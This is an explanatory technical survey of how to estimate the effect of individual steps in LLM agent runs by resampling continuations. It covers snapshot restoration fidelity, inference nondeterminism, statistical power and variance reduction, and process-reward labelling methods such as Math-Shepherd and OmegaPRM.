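| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and state rebuilt by re-executing the prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with the same seed, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
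| Live run and restored snapshot with the stream's position saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

Using the same seed hardly helped, and it hid the fault. The restored runs differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, while unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in about 45% and 84%. In an earlier experiment without seeds, the five copies had disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have alerted anyone who let them run on. Saving the random-number stream's position and restoring it before each continuation removed every difference from the live run. Re-executing the prefix had also worked, because it used up the same random numbers on the way to the chosen step and so left the stream at the same position.

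The final grade never differed, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the mismatch. But the script could try each part of the task up to ten times. Even at the higher failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The unchanged grades are therefore weak evidence about a language-model agent, which might give up on a tool after two failures or run out of steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the mismatch would change a model's behaviour. They also caution that the repair does not prove the snapshots complete, because the snapshots might lack something else that this script never used.

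They found a different fault in AppWorld. They copied saved database files back into place, but the running program kept using a version it had already loaded into memory, so the restore had no effect. It produced no error message, and they found the problem only by comparing the restored state with the saved one. When they cleared the cached databases before restoring, all 25 restored copies matched. They did not test AppWorld's own save and load functions, so the lesson is for people who write their own snapshot code.

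### Exact replay and equality in distribution

How faithful a restoration has to be depends on what we want to estimate. *Exact replay* means that a restored run is bit-for-bit identical to a reference run when both use the same deterministic policy and the same random numbers. *Equality in distribution* is weaker. It requires every possible continuation to be as likely from the restored state as from the original one, though two runs with independent random numbers may differ. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li et al.) uses the weaker condition to define a forkable sandbox as one where any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results after a restore as it would have had without one.

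The step effect is a difference between two averages, so the restored environment only needs to match the original in distribution. If a tool fails at random 5% of the time, a continuation can have different failures from the recorded run, as long as they occur at the same rate. Exact replay matters for counterfactuals about the recorded run, with its random outcomes held fixed.

Restoring copies to the same position in the random number stream can make estimates of averages worse. If all 20 continuations in an arm start from the same position, they face the same sequence of tool failures, so the arm contains 20 samples of the model's choices but only one of the tool's random failures. The remedy is to give each continuation a new seed after the restore, unless the experimenter is deliberately sharing random numbers between the arms to reduce noise.

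A *replay certificate* is a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody has edited anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a different certificate in each case:

- For exact replay, it is the share of restored runs that match the reference under the same random numbers.
- For equality in distribution, it is evidence from repeated runs that a named measure, such as the success rate, agrees with the reference to within a margin fixed in advance. They also want a test showing that the check would detect a faulty restoration.

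The reference has to be the live run or a state rebuilt separately from the prefix, because copies of one snapshot can all share the same fault. The two arms of a comparison also have to start in the same state. If both come from a single restored copy, the difference between them is a valid effect for that copy's state, and comparing the copy with the live run shows whether the effect also applies to the recorded run. If the experimenter restores each arm separately, they also have to check that the starting states match.

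None of the earlier studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reported the kind of certificate it needed. Shah's software is designed to report how often a replayed model call produces the same action, but the paper doesn't say how often it did. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of a published effect might come from the restoration, though the published effects aren't necessarily wrong.

### Making software tasks repeatable

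Li and colleagues needed thousands of coding tasks that would behave the same way after every restore. They took three precautions before training began.

First, they ran each task's reference patch, the known correct fix, three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order. They kept a task only if the tests gave identical results all three times. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, a second collection. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that relied on the order of items in a set, on randomised hashes or on an unstated time zone.

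They also set up a frozen package mirror, which always supplies the same version of every package, even after developers release a newer one. Finally, for the few tasks whose tests use the web, they recorded all HTTP traffic while running the reference patch and played it back during training. They excluded a task if any request differed from the recording in method, address or content.

Three runs often miss occasional failures. If a task's tests fail at random 10% of the time, the probability of three identical results is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so the filter would keep nearly three quarters of such tasks. The filter also tests only the reference patch. An agent's own patch might introduce a race between two threads or run code whose results vary, and the filter would not detect either.

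The filter also changes which tasks the measured effects describe. Bugs that involve timing, ordering or the network are probably more common among the tasks it removes. Rerunning a failing test may be one of the most useful things an agent can do on such bugs, but it achieves nothing on a perfectly repeatable task. The average effect of rerunning a test, measured on the remaining tasks, would therefore be too low for software work in general. Because the filter removes under a tenth of candidates, it may hardly affect an overall average, but it could matter a great deal for particular kinds of steps. Li and colleagues do not report which repositories the discarded tasks came from.

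The rule for web traffic can introduce another kind of selection, because a mismatch may depend on what the agent did. A correct but unusual patch is more likely than one resembling the reference to make a request that wasn't recorded, which excludes the task. Dropping the whole task is still better than dropping only the mismatched continuation, which would remove runs from one arm based on how they turned out.

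Some randomness remained, mainly from tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files. To see how much it might matter, the researchers added noise by replacing the output of some replayed steps with output drawn from earlier reruns. The trained agent's success rate fell from 36.2% without added noise to 35.6% with 5% of steps affected and 34.8% with 10%, in one training run per condition. This noise was roughly symmetrical, but a restoration error that always favoured one arm could do more damage, and averaging over more continuations would not remove it.

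### Variation in the model at temperature 0

Even with a perfect sandbox, the model's output can vary. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by running eight tasks ten times each on five models, including GPT-4o. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between identical runs. When they ran the small Llama-3-8B model on their own hardware without speed optimisations, its output was the same every time, which suggests that the serving software caused the variation.

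In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines identified the main cause, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can matter: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the server splits up long sums. Because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), the same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. We are most likely to study tokens in this middle range, because there the agent could plausibly have done something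 else.

One changed token can alter everything that follows in an agent's run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent, based on the model Qwen3-32B, attempted the benchmark ten times at temperature 0 and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues each time.

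Temperature 0 also changes the policy. In the same study, an agent based on another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Effects measured at temperature 0 would apply to this weaker agent, and replay still would not be exact.

Serving software now offers deterministic modes, which keep the order of operations fixed whatever the batch size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes in two popular systems, vLLM and SGLang. One of their tests closely resembles resuming a run from copied text. They let a model generate a response, then gave the prompt and part of that response to a separate copy of the system and compared the scores for the next token. The arithmetic can differ because a server processes copied text many tokens at a time but generated the original text one token at a time.

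With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 384 comparisons, and the fourth matched in 3. With Gemma-3-4B, none matched in all 384, and the best matched in 192. So even copying a text prefix does not guarantee exact replay. These tests count any difference in the scores as a mismatch, though most such differences would not change the chosen token. The researchers' own system, Vosti, matched in every test, and they formally verified its design. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes, but slower than SGLang's and slower than the ordinary modes of both systems.

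The main drawback of determinism is that it reduces speed. *LLM-42* (2026) found in one test that adding a single request that needed deterministic output to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. It proposes checking only the requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) reports that this approach works well when such requests are rare but is slower than the alternatives when every request needs determinism, as every request would in a resampling experiment that relied on exact replay.

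People who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot choose any of these modes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, and none of the four comparable calls gave the same completion. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

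### When exact replay is impossible

With a hosted model or a live service, the practical aim is equality in distribution. Small numerical differences then matter little as long as both arms run under the same conditions, so that the differences affect them alike. If the original arm runs on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the altered arm runs on Thursday, the measured effect will include the effect of the update. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, ran the methods it compared on the same day, used a fixed model version where the provider offered one, and repeated each episode with three independent samples. Alternating between the arms from one continuation to the next would protect better still, since a change during the day would then affect both.

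The experiment also needs an unedited control. We restore the state, change nothing, and let the agent continue many times. We then compare its success rate with that of reference runs that reached the same step another way, for instance by re-executing the prefix. The recorded run is only one sample, so it cannot serve as the reference.

The experimenter should state in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and this margin should be well below the effects under study. A margin of 5 percentage points is reasonable if the effect is 15 points, but useless if it is 3. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test could easily miss a serious fault in the restoration. If the true success rate is 60% from both states and we run 20 continuations from each, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 30 points either way. Bringing the whole interval within 5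 points takes about 740 continuations from each state, even if the observed difference is zero.

Few people will run that many continuations for one step, but they can pool the control over many steps, with perhaps 10 continuations from each of 74 restored states and 10 from each matching reference. This tests whether the restoration method works on average, although errors in opposite directions at different states could cancel out. Breaking some restorations on purpose, for example by leaving out a file the agent needs, would show whether the control can detect a fault of that size.

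Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that a certificate should count the restorations that crashed or never reached the intended state. Long runs with many open processes are probably the hardest to restore, and if their failures aren't counted, a high agreement rate will describe only the easy cases.

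## How many continuations to run and where to run them

The estimate of 0.15 for reading the test file came from 14 successes in 20 continuations with the original step and 11 in 20 with a redraw. Another 40 continuations would probably have given a different estimate. The more the estimate varies between repeats, the larger an effect must be for the experiment to detect it.

### The error of a success rate and of a difference

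Score each continuation 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true success rate is p, the mean score is p. The mean of the squared score is also p, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent continuations divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the result:

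standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

We don't know p, so we use the observed rate in its place. For 14 successes in 20 the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.10, and for 11 in 20 it is 0.11. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the error is largest when the true rate is near 0.5, and that k continuations can produce only k + 1 different estimates. With eight continuations, the possible success rates are 0.125 apart.

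The arms are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.0105 + 0.0124) = 0.15. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.15 to 0.45. The data are therefore consistent with the step having lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points or raised it by 45.

*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose we call an effect real when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time if there is no effect. For 80% power, the true effect Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of continuations in each arm gives

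n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ².

| Success rates in the two arms | True effect | Continuations needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.15 | 160 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 390 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.05 | 430 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 1,600 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of continuations needed to detect it. With 20 continuations in each arm, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.15 only about 17% of the time. When it did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because an estimate has to reach about 0.30 to count as a detection.

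### Intervals for small or grouped samples

The standard error formula breaks down when every continuation has the same result. After 0 successes in 20 it gives an error of zero, although an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail 20 times in a row with a probability of 12%. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. Writing z for 1.96 and p̂ for the observed rate, its limits are

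[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval is 0 to 0.16 for 0 successes in 20 and 0.48 to 0.85 for 14 in 20. Combining the Wilson intervals for our two arms by a standard method gives −0.14 to 0.41 for the difference, which is slightly narrower than before but has the same practical meaning.

To calculate a bootstrap interval, we draw a new sample of the same size from the recorded continuations, with replacement, and recalculate the effect. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. For one step, the bootstrap adds little, and its interval also has zero width if all the outcomes agree. It is more useful for the average effect of a kind of step over many tasks, where we can resample whole tasks.

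Suppose we measure the effect of reading the tests on 30 tasks, with 20 continuations per arm on each, and the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20. Treating the 600 continuations in each arm as one large sample gives a standard error of 0.028. The correct figure is 0.046, because a different set of 30 tasks would have had a different average effect. A bootstrap accounts for this variation if it resamples tasks rather than individual continuations. Spreading the same 1,200 continuations over 120 tasks, with five per arm on each, would reduce the standard error to 0.033. Adding tasks is therefore better for estimating an average effect, even though five continuations per arm give almost no information about any one step.

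### Testing many steps and choosing the best

If we test all 61 steps of a long run at the 5% level and none of them has an effect, we should expect about three false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶¹, or about 96%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. With 61 tests, each step must pass at the 0.08% level, and detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 360 continuations per arm, up from 160. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and can be used if a few false positives are tolerable. It limits the expected share of false positives among the steps it reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than its rank times 0.05/61, and reports that step and all those ranked before it.

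Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect. If we test for a difference after each 10% of the planned continuations and stop as soon as it is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

Choosing the best alternative and scoring it on the same continuations can greatly inflate its apparent success rate. Suppose four alternatives all have a true success rate of 0.55 and we run each 20 times. The best one will have an observed success rate of 0.66 on average, or 0.72 if there are ten alternatives. A repair that achieves nothing would therefore seem to raise the success rate by 11 or 17 percentage points. Choosing the step with the largest effect has the same problem. If we test 61 steps that have no effect, using separate arms of 20 continuations for each, the largest apparent effect would typically exceed 0.35.

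Zhang's remedy of measuring with a fresh set of continuations works here too. The second set can be small in total because it only has to cover the chosen steps.

### Sharing random numbers between the arms

Much of the error comes from luck after the step, such as which command the agent happens to sample next. Some of this luck cancels if we run the continuations in pairs, one from each arm, and give both members of a pair the same random numbers. For a pair of outcomes Y and Y′,

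Var(Y − Y′) = Var(Y) + Var(Y′) − 2Cov(Y, Y′).

*Same Luck, Different Choice* writes the variance of the difference under shared luck as (1 − ρ) times the variance under independent luck, where ρ measures how closely the paired outcomes agree. In the best case, the original step would succeed in every pair where the alternative succeeds, and in a further 15% of pairs. The variance would then fall from 0.46 to 0.13, and we would need about 45 pairs instead of 160. For an effect of 0.05 near a success rate of one half, the best case would reduce the number of pairs from 1,600 to about 150. The gain is greatest for small effects because a step that changes little would leave most pairs with the same outcome.

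Two branches that share a random number can still choose the same action less often than they could. Suppose the agent's next action is to read, edit or run, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one branch and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the other. The branches can agree at most 90% of the time, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each action (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2). A simple method lays the actions end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and uses one random number to pick the action in both branches. The branches then agree only 80% of the time, because the change in "read" shifts "edit" from 0.5–0.8 in one branch to 0.4–0.7 in the other.

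Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, derives a formula for this loss and finds that it can be extreme with realistic vocabularies. When the best possible agreement was 82%, the simple method's agreement ranged from 63% down to 0.4%, across vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens and several shapes of distribution. The distributions were synthetic, not output from a language model. The method that achieves the 82% needs both branches' probabilities for every token, which takes an extra pass through the model.

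*Same Luck, Different Choice* uses a method that needs only one branch at a time. It adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total, using the same noise in both branches. In the example above, this gives 87% agreement. The noise is indexed by turn, line and position, so both branches have the same noise at the start of the next turn even if one wrote a longer message. The method adds about 2% to generation time.

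Sharing helps less once the branches differ by even one word, because every later probability then depends on a different text. *Same Luck, Different Choice* proves that if the probabilities of any set of next tokens differ by at most ε at each of L positions while the texts still match, the two continuations will be identical with a probability of at least ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^L. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 14% for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. It understates how often outcomes match, since two continuations can use different words and both succeed. In the paper's experiments with search agents, sharing cut the proportion of steps whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. Those agents made at most four searches with deterministic tools, and a coding agent with dozens of steps would probably benefit less.

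Sharing random numbers within a pair of continuations adds no bias if each pair draws new ones. Differences in how the model is served or in the tools then make the two continuations agree less, but they don't shift the average. But reusing the random numbers from one recorded run in every pair measures the effect in that run alone.

A toy example from Mahale shows how replaying a run's later randomness differs from averaging over it. An agent retrieves a good or a bad document with equal probability. A later tool call follows the document 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The document and the tool call each determine half the score. The average score is 0.95 with a good document and 0.50 when the document is redrawn, so the effect of retrieving the good document is 0.45. But if the tool call did the opposite in the recorded run, replaying that outcome gives a score of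 0.5 with either document, so the effect is zero. In the other runs the effect is 0.5, and the average over all runs is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. A zero from replaying one run therefore doesn't prove that the step did nothing.

Mahale also argues that fresh randomness cannot distinguish the retrieval from an earlier step with no influence, because both get the same effect. The effects match only because the paper subtracts the recorded outcome. If we also rerun the original step, the step with no influence gets an effect of zero.

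People who use a hosted model usually can't control its token sampling, but they can often control the random faults in their own sandbox. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) does this in a simulated back office where tools sometimes fail. Each fault depends on the tool, the record it acts on and how often the agent has made that call, so an extra call elsewhere doesn't change it. When two runs of the same agent on the same task get the same faults, the variance of the difference between their outcomes falls by the fraction of outcome variance that the environment's randomness explains. If that fraction is 30%, 112 pairs give the same precision as 160 pairs with independent faults. The reduction in variance is probably smaller when the arms take different steps and so make different calls.

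Sharing one set of faults across a whole arm would be a mistake, because with the same 30% share, 20 continuations with identical faults estimate the success rate only as well as three independent ones. Sakib also warns against assuming that more precise comparisons make training faster. In a toy problem, sharing faults reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the training gradient. In training a small tool-using agent, sharing tool faults raised final success by an average of 5.1 points over three pairs of runs but did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for learning speed.

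### Reusing other estimates

We can also reduce the error without new continuations by borrowing from estimates we already have. ComMCS, a method from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, borrows from the next step in the run. It replaces the estimated value before a step with the mixture

c × (estimate before the step) + (1 − c) × (estimate after the step).

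The value before a step is the average of the values after each step the policy might take, so the mixture is correct on average over those steps. With N continuations at each point, its variance is

c² × V(1 − V)/N + (1 − c)² × (E[V′(1 − V′)]/N + Var(V′)),

where V is the value before the step and V′ the value after it, which varies with the step taken. In our example, where the agent may read the tests, read the documentation or rewrite the code, Var(V′) is 0.04. With eight continuations at each point, the best choice of c is 0.68, and the mixture is as precise as about 12 continuations. Sun and colleagues report a smaller gain in their simulation, where eight do the work of about ten. More continuations don't reduce Var(V′), so the benefit fades as N grows. With 100 at each point, the mixture is worth only about six more.

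ComMCS was designed for training models that grade steps in mathematics. In one test, where a grader chose among 32 solutions to each problem, training the grader with ComMCS raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% with one base model and left it at 29.0% with another. The method's choice of c relies on the assumption that V′ follows a bell curve, and Sun and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other tasks.

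The mixture is a poor choice for measuring the effect of a particular step, where the step is fixed and we no longer average over what the policy might do. If the value is 0.55 before the agent reads the tests and 0.70 after, a mixture with c = 0.9 gives an average of 0.565 for the value before, which shrinks the effect from 0.15 to 0.135. In general, the mixture multiplies both the effect and its standard error by c, so the effect is no easier to detect.

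Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, reduce variance by reusing the next-token probabilities that the model calculates while sampling. Their method needs a "potential", which for our purposes would be a guess at the chance of success from any partial transcript. At each token, the method compares the guess for the token the model drew with the average guess over all the tokens the model might have drawn. The difference measures luck, and the method subtracts some of it from the outcome. A perfect guess would remove all the variance.

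This adds no bias if the guess is fixed beforehand. If the guess is learned from the same samples, they have to be split so that each sample's correction uses a guess learned only from other samples. Re and colleagues report that the median variance fell by 36% when they estimated how often a watermark detector would flag a text, and by 12% for rare events. Nobody appears to have tried the method on agents' success rates. Doing so could take a lot of computation because it needs a guess for every plausible next token.

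The simplest way to borrow information from other steps is to pool similar ones. Suppose reading the tests has an average effect of 0.05 across many tasks, and the true effects vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.10. Our estimate of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.15, so we give it a weight of 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.31 and give the group average the rest. The pooled estimate is 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.08. Across many such steps, pooling is more accurate than taking each estimate at face value, but it is biased for any unusual step. If reading the tests in one run had a true effect of 0.45, the pooled estimate would average only 0.17. Someone looking for the one step that decided a run should avoid pooling, or use it only to rank candidates.

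### What the continuations cost

Running N continuations at each of m points takes Nm continuations in total. If the environment is deterministic, continuing after step 3 is the same as continuing just before step 4. One set of continuations can therefore serve as both the original arm for step 3 and the redraw arm for step 4, which halves the number of continuations needed to test every step. However, any error in the shared set affects both estimates. If the set happens to succeed too often, the estimated effect of step 3 will be too high and that of step 4 too low.

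The number of tokens grows faster than the number of continuations. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, work this out for a reasoning trace of K tokens sampled at every s-th token. There are about K/s points, and a continuation from a typical point has to generate about half the trace again, so the total is roughly

N × (K/s) × (K/2) = NK²/2s tokens.

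Doubling the trace's length doubles both the number of points and the length of each continuation, so it quadruples the compute needed. If we test a fixed number of points instead, the compute grows in proportion to the trace's length.

The reasoning traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length takes about 14,400 continuations. At an average of 2,104 tokens each, that is 30 million tokens, about 7,200 times as many as in the original trace. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran 16 continuations at every 16th token, which for the same trace would come to about 4,200 continuations and 9 million tokens. The model also has to process the text before each point. With 100 continuations per sentence, that adds about 300,000 tokens if the server stores the result and reuses it for every continuation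 from that point, or another 30 million if it reprocesses the text each time.

For agents, we also have to count the time that tools take. Testing every step of a 61-step run with 20 continuations per step requires 1,220 continuations. If each has about 30 steps left, the agent makes about 37,000 tool calls, which take 52 hours of machine time at five seconds each. Restoring the environment 1,220 times adds nearly five hours if we re-execute the actions at the speed Dong and colleagues measured, or less than nine minutes if we use the faster of the two virtual-machine snapshots. All of this can run in parallel, so the wait may be short, but the cost would still be high. Twenty continuations per step would reliably detect only very large effects, and using 160 would multiply these totals by eight.

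### Spending less

To run fewer continuations, we could divide the 61 steps into eight blocks, estimate the value at the start of each, and look inside only the blocks where it changes a lot. If one block accounts for most of the change, this takes about 15 estimates instead of 61. A binary search for the first error extends this idea by halving the range each time. Both approaches can miss steps whose effects cancel. If the agent deletes a file at step 20, which lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, and restores it at step 22, the value will be the same at both ends of the block.

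Another option is to stop early when the answer is clear. AMCS, introduced in *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025), does this when labelling steps of mathematical reasoning. It runs six continuations from each point and sorts them into three groups by length and model confidence. It then adds continuations, up to a limit of 32, while the group estimates remain uncertain, as measured by half the width of the Wilson interval. The extra continuations are ordinary samples from the same point, and the method weights each group by its size, so the final estimate is the overall success rate and the groups affect only when sampling stops.

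AMCS used an average of 20 continuations at points with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and about seven at points below 0.2 or above 0.8. Earlier methods used 16 everywhere. These numbers suit training labels, where errors partly average out over many examples, but they are too small for judging one step. At a success rate of 0.5, even 32 continuations leave an uncertainty of plus or minus 16 percentage points. Ma and colleagues set AMCS's target half-width at 0.1, which takes about 16 continuations at 95% confidence even if all of them fail, so an average of seven suggests that they used a looser confidence level.

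Early stopping can also bias the estimate. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, and we stop if the first six continuations all fail but otherwise run 32. The first six all fail 26% of the time, and we then record a rate of zero. Over many such points, the recorded rate averages 15.7% instead of 20%. Running a fresh set of continuations of fixed size for any point that matters removes this bias.

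We can also choose points where an intervention is likely to change the outcome. *Same Luck, Different Choice* picks each step with a probability proportional to

√(chance that the paired outcomes differ / cost in tokens).

If two steps are equally likely to change the outcome, but testing the first takes nine times as much compute because it comes earlier in the run, the rule picks the second three times as often. A small model predicts the chance that a step changes the outcome from the agent's success rate on the task, the outcome of the run, how uncertain the agent was at that step, and the step's type and position. Every step has at least a minimum probability of being picked. Dividing each measured effect by the probability of picking that step keeps the results unbiased, but gives unlikely picks a large weight. A step with a 5% chance of selection has a weight of 20, so one lucky outcome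 there can distort the total. During training, the method generated 1.7 times as many tokens as ordinary GRPO.

Selecting uncertain steps works well for redraws, which show almost no effect at near-certain steps. But it will miss confident mistakes, such as a wrong command that the agent is 99% sure of, where forcing the right command could make the run succeed. Selecting tasks with middling success rates also leaves out useful cases. Bogdan and colleagues studied questions that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time, which leaves room for a step to raise or lower the success rate, but the findings may not apply to questions the model almost never solves.

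Screening with very few continuations per point can miss a harmful step because the estimates are noisy. Suppose one of the 61 steps lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points and the others have no effect. We could run a small number of continuations at each point, keep the three steps with the largest apparent drops, and test those three with 160 fresh continuations per arm. With ten continuations per point, the harmful step is among those three only about 36% of the time. With 40, it is among them about 85% of the time, and the whole search takes 3,400 continuations, compared with 9,760 for running 160 at every point. It also helps to test some steps chosen at random from those the screening rejected. If some of them have large effects, the screening rule is missing steps that matter.

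## Labelling steps by the success of sampled continuations

A handful of continuations is too few to judge one step, but it can be enough for training data, where the errors partly average out. Since 2023, researchers have resampled this way to produce *process labels*, scores used to train a model to grade intermediate steps. The trained model, called a process reward model, can choose among finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones or supply rewards during training.

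Earlier step labels came from people. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of solutions to mathematics problems. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect because the annotators have to understand the mathematics.

### Math-Shepherd

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a language model. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer and measured it as follows.

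1. Two models each write 15 solutions to every training problem.
2. After each step of each solution, another model, the *completer*, finishes the solution eight times.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one.
4. The step receives a label based on how many of the eight answers match.

The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

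The soft label estimates the value just after the step, with the completer as the continuation policy. It doesn't measure the step's effect, because no continuations are run from an alternative step for comparison.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to harder competition problems (MATH). They trained their graders on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found that soft labels worked about as well. In one test, one of these graders chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choice was correct 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the most common answer and 45.3% for a grader trained only on final outcomes. Combining the first grader's scores with how often each answer appeared raised accuracy to 48.1%.

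To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard label, based on four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, matched their judgments 86% of the time. This is probably a favourable case, since the problems are easy and the completer had trained on them. The labels became markedly worse when the researchers removed those problems from the completer's training data.

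### What the hard label measures

Agreement with the human judgements fell when Wang and colleagues ran more than four continuations, which is odd for a measurement. The reason lies in the definition of the hard label. If the true value of a prefix is V, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is

P(marked good) = 1 − (1 − V)^N.

| True chance of success | Marked good with 4 continuations | With 8 | With 32 |
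|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 94% | nearly 100% |

With eight continuations, a prefix that leads to failure nine times in ten still has a 57% chance of a good label. If two solutions contained this prefix and we labelled each separately, the labels would disagree about half the time. More continuations make the label more consistent but don't bring it closer to the value. As N grows, the label increasingly measures whether the completer can ever succeed from that point, and a model that sometimes corrects itself can succeed from many wrong steps. The soft label doesn't drift this way, and Wang and colleagues found that it moved closer to the human judgements as N grew.

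### Binary search for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which needs fewer continuations than labelling every step. It relies on the idea that a grader needs labels only up to the first error in a solution. The method runs eight continuations from the midpoint of a failed solution. If any succeeds, it assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. For a solution of 16 steps, this takes four rounds and 32 continuations, compared with 128 for labelling every step.

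The search relies on every hard label being correct, because one wrong label can send it into the wrong half for good. Suppose the first error is at step 5 and the model still succeeds 10% of the time from any later point. The search checks the prefixes ending at steps 8, 4, 6 and 5, and it finds the error only if all eight continuations fail from each of steps 8, 6 and 5. Eight continuations all fail with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the search finds the error with a probability of 0.43³, or about 8%. Labelling every step in order and stopping at the first with no successes would find it about 43% of the time. The search does better when errors are harder to recover from. To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues ran 32 continuations from the start of each problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved.

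OmegaPRM also saves its continuations in a tree. If a prefix sometimes leads to success, a failed continuation from it gives the method another solution to search for an error. The method prioritizes failures that start from high-value prefixes, because those failures contain mistakes that the model usually avoids. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by labelling every step.

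The OmegaPRM paper reports that the method raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which reached 67.2% without a grader. Weighting the votes with a grader trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and one trained on OmegaPRM's labels gave 69.4%.

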